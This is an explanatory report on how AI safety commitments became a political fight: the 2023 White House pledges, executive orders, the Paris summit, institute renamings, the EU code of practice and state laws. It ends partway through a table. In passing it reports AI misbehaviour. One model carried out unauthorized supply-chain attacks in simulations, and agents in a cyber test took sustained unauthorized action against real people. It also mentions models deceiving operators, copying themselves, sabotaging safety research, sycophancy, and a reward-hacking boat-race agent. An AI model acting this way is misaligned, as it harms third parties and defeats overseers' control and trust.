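# How AI Safety Commitments Became a Political Fight over Ideology and Competition

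## What developers promise and what critics say about the promises

An AI safety commitment is a developer's public promise to test, restrict, delay or withhold an AI system because of the harm it might do. Most of the disputed promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These include OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. The companies began making these promises jointly in 2023, at the urging of President Joe Biden's administration. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, officials, rival firms and commentators attacked the promises as partisan ideology, as a scheme to burden competitors, or as a handicap in the race with China. By the end of 2026, the dispute had spread to state legislatures, military contracts, the courts and a midterm election.

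### The kinds of commitment

The simplest promise is to test AI systems before release. In July 2023 seven companies committed to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", carried out partly by independent experts, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or with breaking into computers. A federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now runs some of these tests. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to Goldman's *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026).

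A capability threshold is an if-then rule: if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must apply stricter safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which rests on this idea, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". Anthropic (2026) reported that it began applying the third level to relevant models in May 2025. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block material useful for chemical and biological weapons. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared other companies' policies on the same few components: capability thresholds, protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, limits on access to dangerous abilities, and conditions for halting deployment. OpenAI has its own version,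 the Preparedness Framework. In September 2026, the company judged for the first time that a model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Usage restrictions are contract terms or policies that forbid customers to use a model for stated purposes. The best-known example concerns the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive named two uses that the company's contracts with the department had never included: mass domestic surveillance, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.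 Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Anthropic enforced these limits through its contract terms and through safeguards in the models.

Some developers also promise to publish what they know about the risks. In February 2026 Anthropic released a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might pursue its own goals and sabotage people's work. The company had concluded that the model fell below the threshold that required such a report, but it published one anyway because it found that conclusion more subjective and harder to reach with confidence than it liked. Later that month it promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, with some redactions.

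The most demanding promise is to pause training. Anthropic's original wording was weaker than its reputation suggests. The company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, still read the old policy as a commitment to pause, and Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), however, describes an actual pause that summer. The company halted reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

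### From the White House pledges to the repeal

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI came to the White House on July 21, 2023. The seven companies promised to test their systems, guard their model weights, publicly report their systems' limitations, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and study harms such as bias and discrimination. The pledges were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them.

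Biden went further on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Much of it instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 applied to companies. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defense. Developers of powerful "dual-use" models had to tell the government about their training plans, protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until officials wrote a better definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

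Section 4.2 required companies to report but did not oblige them to hold back a model that did badly. Even so, an analyst for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, challenged its legal basis, arguing that earlier presidents had used the Defense Production Act for tangible shortages and production crises, and that Biden lacked the statutory authority to use it to regulate AI.

The next round of promises came at an international summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, where 16 companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Mistral AI of France, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which risks would become intolerable. The UK government announced that the companies would "not develop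 or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. The wording is about as strong as a safety promise gets, but this promise too was voluntary, and the signatories could change their approach if they explained why.

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda he canceled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to find and undo actions taken under the old order that hindered American AI dominance.

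Of the promises and rules from 2023 and 2024, only the reporting duty had the force of federal law, and it lasted less than 15 months. Usage restrictions differ because customers accept them by signing a contract. Some promises have since become legal duties elsewhere. Anthropic noted that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a document matching its practices to the Californian and European requirements.

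### The objections

Critics of the promises mostly frame them in terms of ideology or competition. In the ideological framing, a safety commitment expresses a political or moral creed, not a technical judgment. In the competitive framing, it is a handicap in the rivalry between firms or states, or a weapon against competitors. Trump used both framings in his replacement order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and condemned earlier policies as barriers to innovation.

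Critics who see an ideology in the promises can cite the texts themselves. Biden wrote in his order that AI policy must be "consistent with my Administration's dedication to advancing equity and civil rights", and the seven companies' 2023 pledges included both research on discrimination and tests for biological danger. Someone who regards equity programs as partisan could reasonably conclude that "safety" had become a label for a wider political program, and that a few companies were building its values into software that everyone would use. Trump's January 20 order told agencies to end "unlawful and radical DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The objection applies much less to section 4.2 of Biden's order, which required companies to report test results on biological weapons, software exploits and models that copy themselves, all subjects that are hard to call partisan.

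Critics also say the promises serve the firms that make them. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or firm shapes regulation to serve itself rather than the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In this kind of strategy, familiar from other industries, a firm frightens the public, asks for rules, and gets ones that it can afford to follow but a start-up cannot. A commentator in The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* made a similar point about OpenAI in 2026, noting that mandatory reviews before release would favor large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

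Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported Sacks's charge but rejected it, judging that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe what they say. They probably do, but sincere people can still propose a rule that happens to protect their company, so the charge should be judged by who would pay for the rule. Sincerity also doesn't satisfy some people who are more worried about AI than Anthropic is. Albergotti quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who grants that Anthropic's staff are worried but accuses the company of "tractability washing", meaning that by building AI while talking about safety, it makes the danger look manageable and gives everyone else an excuse to build.

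Critics also argue that a company that tests longer, or stops, bears the burden alone while rivals that made no promise carry on. If the rival is Chinese, they say, the United States loses ground and the world becomes no safer. The burden is real. OpenAI said that securing its research in 2026 came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei answers that Anthropic takes the race seriously, pointing to the several hundred million dollars in revenue it gave up by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and to its support for controls on chip exports. This is good evidence of the company's loyalties, but it doesn't show that a unilateral pause would leave the United States no worse off. Anthropic has conceded part of the critics' point, writing that its strictest planned safeguards might prove impossible without collective action.

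Critics of usage restrictions question a developer's authority to limit what the military does with a model. The Pentagon wanted an any-lawful-use clause, which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law allows, regardless of the developer's own policy. Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, said Amodei had a "God complex" and wanted "to personally control" the military, Fortune reported. The argument behind the insults is serious. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, voters can remove the people in charge, and nobody elected a software executive to add further limits. Amodei accepts that military decisions belong to the department but denies that two exclusions in a contract amount to making those decisions.

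Critics on the left make nearly the opposite complaint, that the promises restrain companies too little. They see the promises as publicity that takes the place of laws legislators would otherwise pass. Four major developers agreed at a British summit in 2023 to open their systems to testing before release, yet by late April 2024 three of them had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Some people who welcomed the pledges also wanted laws to follow. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, quoted in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called them a first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations". Tech Monitor reported that the AI scientist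 Yoshua Bengio said much the same about the Seoul commitments.

Developers accused of using voluntary promises to avoid regulation can reply that they ask for binding rules themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, for example, calls for governments to impose safety and security requirements on companies like OpenAI. But lobbying for such rules exposes developers to Sacks's objection that they are pursuing regulatory capture.

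### The defense

Defenders of the promises base much of their case on the argument that the engineers who build a model know what it cannot do reliably. Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defense, but that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He said the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to improve their reliability. The rest of the defenders' case is that a seller may choose its terms and a buyer who dislikes them may go elsewhere. Amodei acknowledged the department's right to switch suppliers and offered to help it do so.

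Both arguments have limits. Engineering knowledge supports the restriction on weapons far better than the one on surveillance, which Amodei defended as a matter of democratic values. He argued that the law has fallen behind because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He may well be right, but this is a political judgment, so Michael's objection is stronger here. Engineers also don't always know what their models can do. Anthropic admitted that its models pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. A buyer can go elsewhere only if other sellers offer different terms, and in February 2026 more than 100 Google workers asked their company for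 similar limits on military use of its Gemini models.

### What a description decides

How officials describe a safety commitment affects which office handles it. Biden treated model testing largely as a question of technical standards and gave much of the work to the Commerce Department. In his replacement order, Trump treated Biden's policies as barriers to leadership and assigned their review to his advisers on science, on national security, and on AI and cryptocurrency, the last of which was Sacks's post. By June 2026 the administration was describing advanced models as a cybersecurity problem, and Trump ordered a classified process for measuring their abilities, involving the departments of War, Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

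The way a dispute over AI safety is described also affects which legal tools seem to fit it. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from covered contracts as a danger to national security systems. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treats Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to security. Purchasing rules suit a complaint about ideological bias. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The case for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, is stronger when a state's safety law is described as an obstacle in a contest with China than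 when it is described as consumer protection, which looks like ordinary state business.

The move to a classified process also changes who counts as an expert. Biden told agencies to consider, where feasible, the views of industry, academia, civil society and labor unions. In a classified process, only people with security clearances judge the results, and outsiders can't check them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman in May 2026 that evaluations are a policy tool and "not actually data-driven", and worried that the administration wanted to own them as a political tool.

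## Safety after the 2025 Paris summit in Washington, London and Brussels

In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, the US vice president told other governments that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Within four months, Britain and the United States had each removed "safety" from the name of the institute that tests frontier models, and by November the European Commission had proposed postponing a large part of its AI law. The change in vocabulary is easier to trace than how far the work changed with it, which differs between the three capitals.

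### The Paris summit

The Paris meeting of February 10 and 11, 2025, was the third in a series of AI summits. Britain had called the first one, in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. France called its own the AI Action Summit, so "safety" was already gone from the title when JD Vance spoke there on his first foreign trip as vice president. He told the delegates, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," as Nover (2025) reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Countries would win it, he said, by building power plants and chip factories.

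Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists Vance's four priorities: to make American AI the global standard, avoid excessive regulation, remove ideological bias from AI, and pursue growth that benefits workers. Most of these reflect the competitive framing, while the one on bias reflects the ideological framing. Vance also warned that when a large company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules serve the public or the company. Sacks directed the same suspicion at Anthropic that October. Adamson and Madhani (2025) saw the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks, and as evidence of a widening three-way rift over the technology's future.

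Vance's argument was about priorities, and he did not call the risks imaginary. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a sympathetic account, noted his remark that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* described a choice between "permissionless innovation", which lets people build without first proving that a product is harmless, and the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on the builder. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a move away from treating AI as "inherently a safety issue". Objecting to that treatment is reasonable for a technology with thousands of routine uses, but the objection is weaker against the tests described earlier, which concern a handful of the most capable models and a short list of weapons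 and cyberattacks. Nine months before the summit, the American government had argued the reverse, when the Commerce Department announced that "safety fosters innovation".

The summit's declaration was mild. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that Brussels was preparing to back it a week before the meeting. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, governments promised to narrow digital divides, support the United Nations' development goals and favor a diverse AI industry with open models. "Safe" remained as one adjective in a list, after "human rights based, human-centric, ethical". The governments set no capability thresholds and added nothing to what companies had promised in Seoul.

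HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 signatories to the declaration, among them China, Australia and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not sign. A British government spokesperson complained that the declaration offered too little that was practical on global governance, and the government also thought it passed over the harder questions about national security, the risks it considered most important. The American reasons have to be inferred from Vance's speech, in which he made nearly the opposite complaint, that governments were dwelling on risk.

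### The British institute

Three days after Vance spoke, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now called the AI Security Institute.

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had founded the institute in 2023 with a wide brief. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the science and technology department (DSIT), named four subjects for testing: misuse, "societal impacts", developers' safeguards and loss of control. Misuse included help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons. Societal impacts covered psychological harm, manipulation, effects on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Loss of control meant a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist their attempts to intervene. The department wrote that "both AI safety and security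 are in scope". It also said the institute would not regulate, decide on releases or certify any model as safe.

Kyle gave a shorter list in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and announced a partnership with the defense ministry's science laboratory. The department added that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet in the same press release Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start.

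Those statements don't fit the 2023 paper. The Independent recalled Sunak's promise that the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The statements may still fit the work the institute's researchers had been doing, which can be roughly checked against the list of posts on the AI Security Institute's blog. Between February 2024 and the renaming, the institute published about 25 posts, which covered cyber and chemical tests, evaluation software, joint tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting). No title from before or after the renaming mentions bias or discrimination. Titles are a crude measure, since a longer paper could include an experiment on bias, but they suggest that Kyle gave up a subject the institute had promised to study and had hardly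 begun to publish on.

Kyle's list also left out loss of control, but the government continued to treat it as a risk. Ten days after Munich, it told Parliament in a written statement that risks might come not only from malicious users "but from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In spring 2025 the institute's researchers published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model can copy itself. They examined several Claude models for misalignment that November, and in April 2026 reported on whether models would sabotage safety research. Although its name now referred to security, the institute spent much of autumn 2026 on what its founders had called loss of control. In September its researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models. They also had to disclose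 that AI agents in one of their own routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

Some of the old "societal impacts" work also survived. The institute published a large study of how chatbots persuade people, another on whether they mislead voters, and a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever is asking. The voter study is close to the questions about speech that the institute had supposedly dropped. The clearest additions are on crime, including an approach to AI-generated child abuse images in December 2025 and a method for measuring how models assist fraud.

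In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name "better reflects" a focus on serious risks with security implications. Judging by the blog, this is roughly right, and most of what changed in Britain was the description. The AI Security Institute's home page still refers to making AI "safe, secure and beneficial". Its official mission, as stated on the government's website, is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which is broad enough to cover everything in the 2023 paper. Ministers give safety a lower priority. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) opens with AI's opportunities and the growth of British firms, and only then turns to keeping the country "safe from threats".

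### Two new names in Washington

The American institute had also started with a broad remit, which included risks to "national security, public safety, and individual rights", according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had long used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", though the center would make sure that their systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory". The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, and a week earlier Lutnick himself had described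 the center's job as answering "Is this a safe model?" without regulating, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The center's task list no longer mentioned individual rights. The center would test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a phrase that covers much of what Biden's reporting rule had covered and leaves little room for speculative dangers. Two of its duties concerned international competition. It would assess adversaries' AI systems, looking for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and it would defend American technology abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". The center remained inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and still relied on voluntary agreements with developers.

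The center's published work with the British institute shows the shift in emphasis. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested two American models before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026 they jointly reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, trailed the leading American closed models at cyberattacks. The center also assessed GLM-5.2, from China's Z.ai. It went on testing unreleased American models under agreements with their makers, but its public reports covered the shortcomings of Chinese systems more than those of American ones, until the reports stopped in the summer of 2026.

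The second renaming came from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial" and had nothing to do with safety. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix 2026) traces the campaign from an aside in July 2025 ("I don't like anything that's artificial") through an online poll to a speech at the United Nations on September 22, 2026. A week after the speech, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", and to "not acknowledge" the old terms. By mid-October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

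NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's remit under its new name. The text is almost identical to the June 2025 version, but replaces "AI" with "SI" and the name of a particular laboratory with "NIST staff". It lists the same demonstrable risks and the same duty to resist foreign regulation. Officials also left an old name in place, the Department of Defense. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

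Giella notes that developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the word that season in a warning about losing control. The new name is odd for a center that tests whether today's chatbots can help with chemical weapons, because in the developers' sense it refers to systems that worry people far more. Trump seems to have partly noticed the problem. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said on December 4. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

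The center's budget and leadership have mattered more than either of its names. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the center is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the administration fired a new director within days of hiring them. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report there informally. Some critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please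 the industry, while other observers think that being closer to the president may bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funds.

Congress could settle some of this with a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the center into law and authorize its funding. The House science committee advanced the bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

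### The argument over a narrower mission

People who favor the narrower remit can point to DSIT's 2023 argument that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. In the same paper, DSIT named several British bodies already working on AI's social effects, including the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. A small team of scarce specialists should arguably do the work that nobody else can. The results of security tests are also easier to check. Testers can find out whether a model completes a simulated break-in, whereas experts disagree about what an unbiased answer to a political question would look like.

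The narrower remit has also attracted support that a broader one might have lost. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the 2025 change as a continuation of the "core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan backing. That backing was an achievement so soon after Trump repealed Biden's order, when a testing body associated with equity programs would have been an easy target. But the center's budget shows that this support has so far brought little funding.

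The case against dropping bias is that it harms people now, and that the other groups left to study it lack access to the models. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the bodies that might be expected to take over the work, who was not reassured. DSIT had written that most evaluations of advanced models take place inside the companies, and that outsiders cannot verify them. The government institutes are the exception, since developers let them test some models before release. A university team that wants to study discrimination generally has to wait until the product is on sale, and can't see what the developer changed or why.

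The AI Now Institute (2025), a critic of the large technology companies, saw the British partnership with the defense laboratory as a sign that the government was moving toward military use of frontier AI. It also warned that the models' own cyber weaknesses endanger national security. If the government is moving that way, "security" could come to mean helping the armed forces adopt these systems as well as checking them. The British blog gives little support to this fear so far, because it keeps publishing unflattering results about the models tested.

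On balance, the critics are right that both governments dropped a promise. Their case is weaker if they claim that either institute stopped a large program of public work on bias, since the British institute had shown little sign of starting one. The loss is mainly of work that might have developed later. Neither country now has a public body with both early access to frontier models and instructions that cover discrimination.

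### Brussels

The European Union signed the Paris declaration and kept its AI Act, which had entered into force in August 2024. But on the day Vance spoke, the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted a work program that dropped a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI, saying it foresaw no agreement.

The Act's rules on general-purpose models bear most directly on safety commitments. Since August 2, 2025, developers of these models have had to document them and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Independent experts drafted a code of practice to explain how developers can meet these obligations, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and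 security. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a straightforward way to show that they comply with the Act, but those that refuse must prove their compliance by other means.

The firms' answers don't sort neatly into friends and enemies of safety:

| Developer | Signed | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | The whole code | Broad agreement with its aims; Anthropic said it matched practices the company already followed |
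| Google | The whole code | Signed while warning that the Act and code could slow AI in Europe, citing copyright, approvals and trade secrets |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Supports AI safety; considers other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright terms an overreach |
| Meta | None | Legal uncertainty, and measures that in its view go far beyond the Act |

Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral also signed the full code. Meta had the broadest objection. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Even xAI, Elon Musk's company and a critic of European regulation, accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk, though it objected to the one on copyright. The dispute over the code was therefore largely about intellectual property, paperwork and legal exposure, and only partly about whether developers should test for dangerous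 abilities.

In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to "stop the clock" on the EU's AI Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were hurting Europe's ability to compete. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness was widely cited in Brussels, called for a pause on the rules for high-risk systems. On November 19 the Commission proposed delaying those rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

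Under the Act, high-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Its reasons were partly economic and partly practical, since the bodies writing the standards were late and companies could not follow the standards until they were written. The European Parliament and the member states had to approve the change. More than 100 civil society groups attacked the wider package as a retreat from fundamental rights.

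The Commission wanted to delay the Act's rules on hiring, lending and education, but not its systemic-risk duties. The Act allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code's safety chapter requires every signatory with a model that poses systemic risk to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Discrimination is not one of the four, although signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights more generally. The Act deals with discrimination chiefly through the rules the Commission wanted to delay.

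## The charge of regulatory capture and the fight over state laws

David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, two weeks after California adopted its first law on frontier AI. That law and similar laws in other states use numerical thresholds to define whom they cover, so the accusation can be checked against those thresholds.

### The October 2025 exchange

The quarrel began with Jack Clark's speech at a Berkeley conference, which he published in a newsletter on October 13. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that they are creatures. Clark called himself optimistic about the technology but also "deeply afraid" of it. Tests of Anthropic's newest model had found more signs of situational awareness, meaning it sometimes behaved as if it knew what it was.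 AI tools were already writing parts of the systems that would train their successors. He also recalled a 2016 OpenAI experiment in which a program learning a boat-racing game never finished the race, because it could score more by circling and hitting the same targets while its boat burned.

The policy in the speech was mild by comparison. Clark wanted developers to listen to labor groups, religious leaders and the public. He also wanted the public to force developers to "share economic data," along with data on mental health, child safety and misaligned systems. His remark that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" does help his accusers, as does his prediction that a crisis would come. But he wanted a disclosure regime in place beforehand, and it would apply to his own company.

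Sacks answered on X the next day. Besides accusing Anthropic of a capture strategy, he claimed it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Krishnan also described the safety lobby as a traditional ally of the left, and Sacks had accused the company of making "woke AI" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). The competitive and ideological charges thus arrived together, although they attribute the same conduct to different motives, crushing start-ups and advancing an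 ideology, and a company could have either without the other.

Clark's reply was conciliatory. He wrote that work with start-ups had shaped Anthropic's views on regulation, including its preference for a federal standard, and he offered to work with Sacks on that standard.

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, more bluntly called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in it. He also counted Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the good guys, and criticized unnamed laboratories whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist". Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Elon Musk, whose xAI was missing from Hoffman's list, endorsed Sacks in one word. Neither side had yet discussed what any law required.

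Dario Amodei responded a week after Sacks's post with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that California's new law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He also said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". He preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. In response to the argument that state rules would hand China the lead, he said that selling American chips to China was the larger danger.

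Albergotti traced the hostility to a disagreement about the technology. Sacks saw AI improving gradually in a competitive market, with people still needed to supervise it, a view that makes warnings of catastrophe look like salesmanship. Clark thought AI might learn to improve itself, in which case Sacks's calm would be premature.

### The state laws

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was the strictest. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it, and the legislature passed it in August 2024. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

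OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should set safety rules of this kind. Meta and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz worried about its effect on open models, which anyone can download and alter, because developers could hardly take responsibility for what others did with them. Eight members of Congress from California also objected, an unusual intervention in a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Musk supported it. Anthropic first asked for changes, including the removal of penalties that the state could impose before any harm occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

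Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. The first objection has grown stronger since then, as the figures on computing power below show.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and the next law, SB 53, followed their approach. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) explains that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. Because companies know the most about the risks, the approach lets them design their own precautions, but requires them to disclose these and gives public bodies the means to check them. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

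New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

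| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and of some costly modifications of them | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly audits, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of the training compute; 30% for repeat violations |
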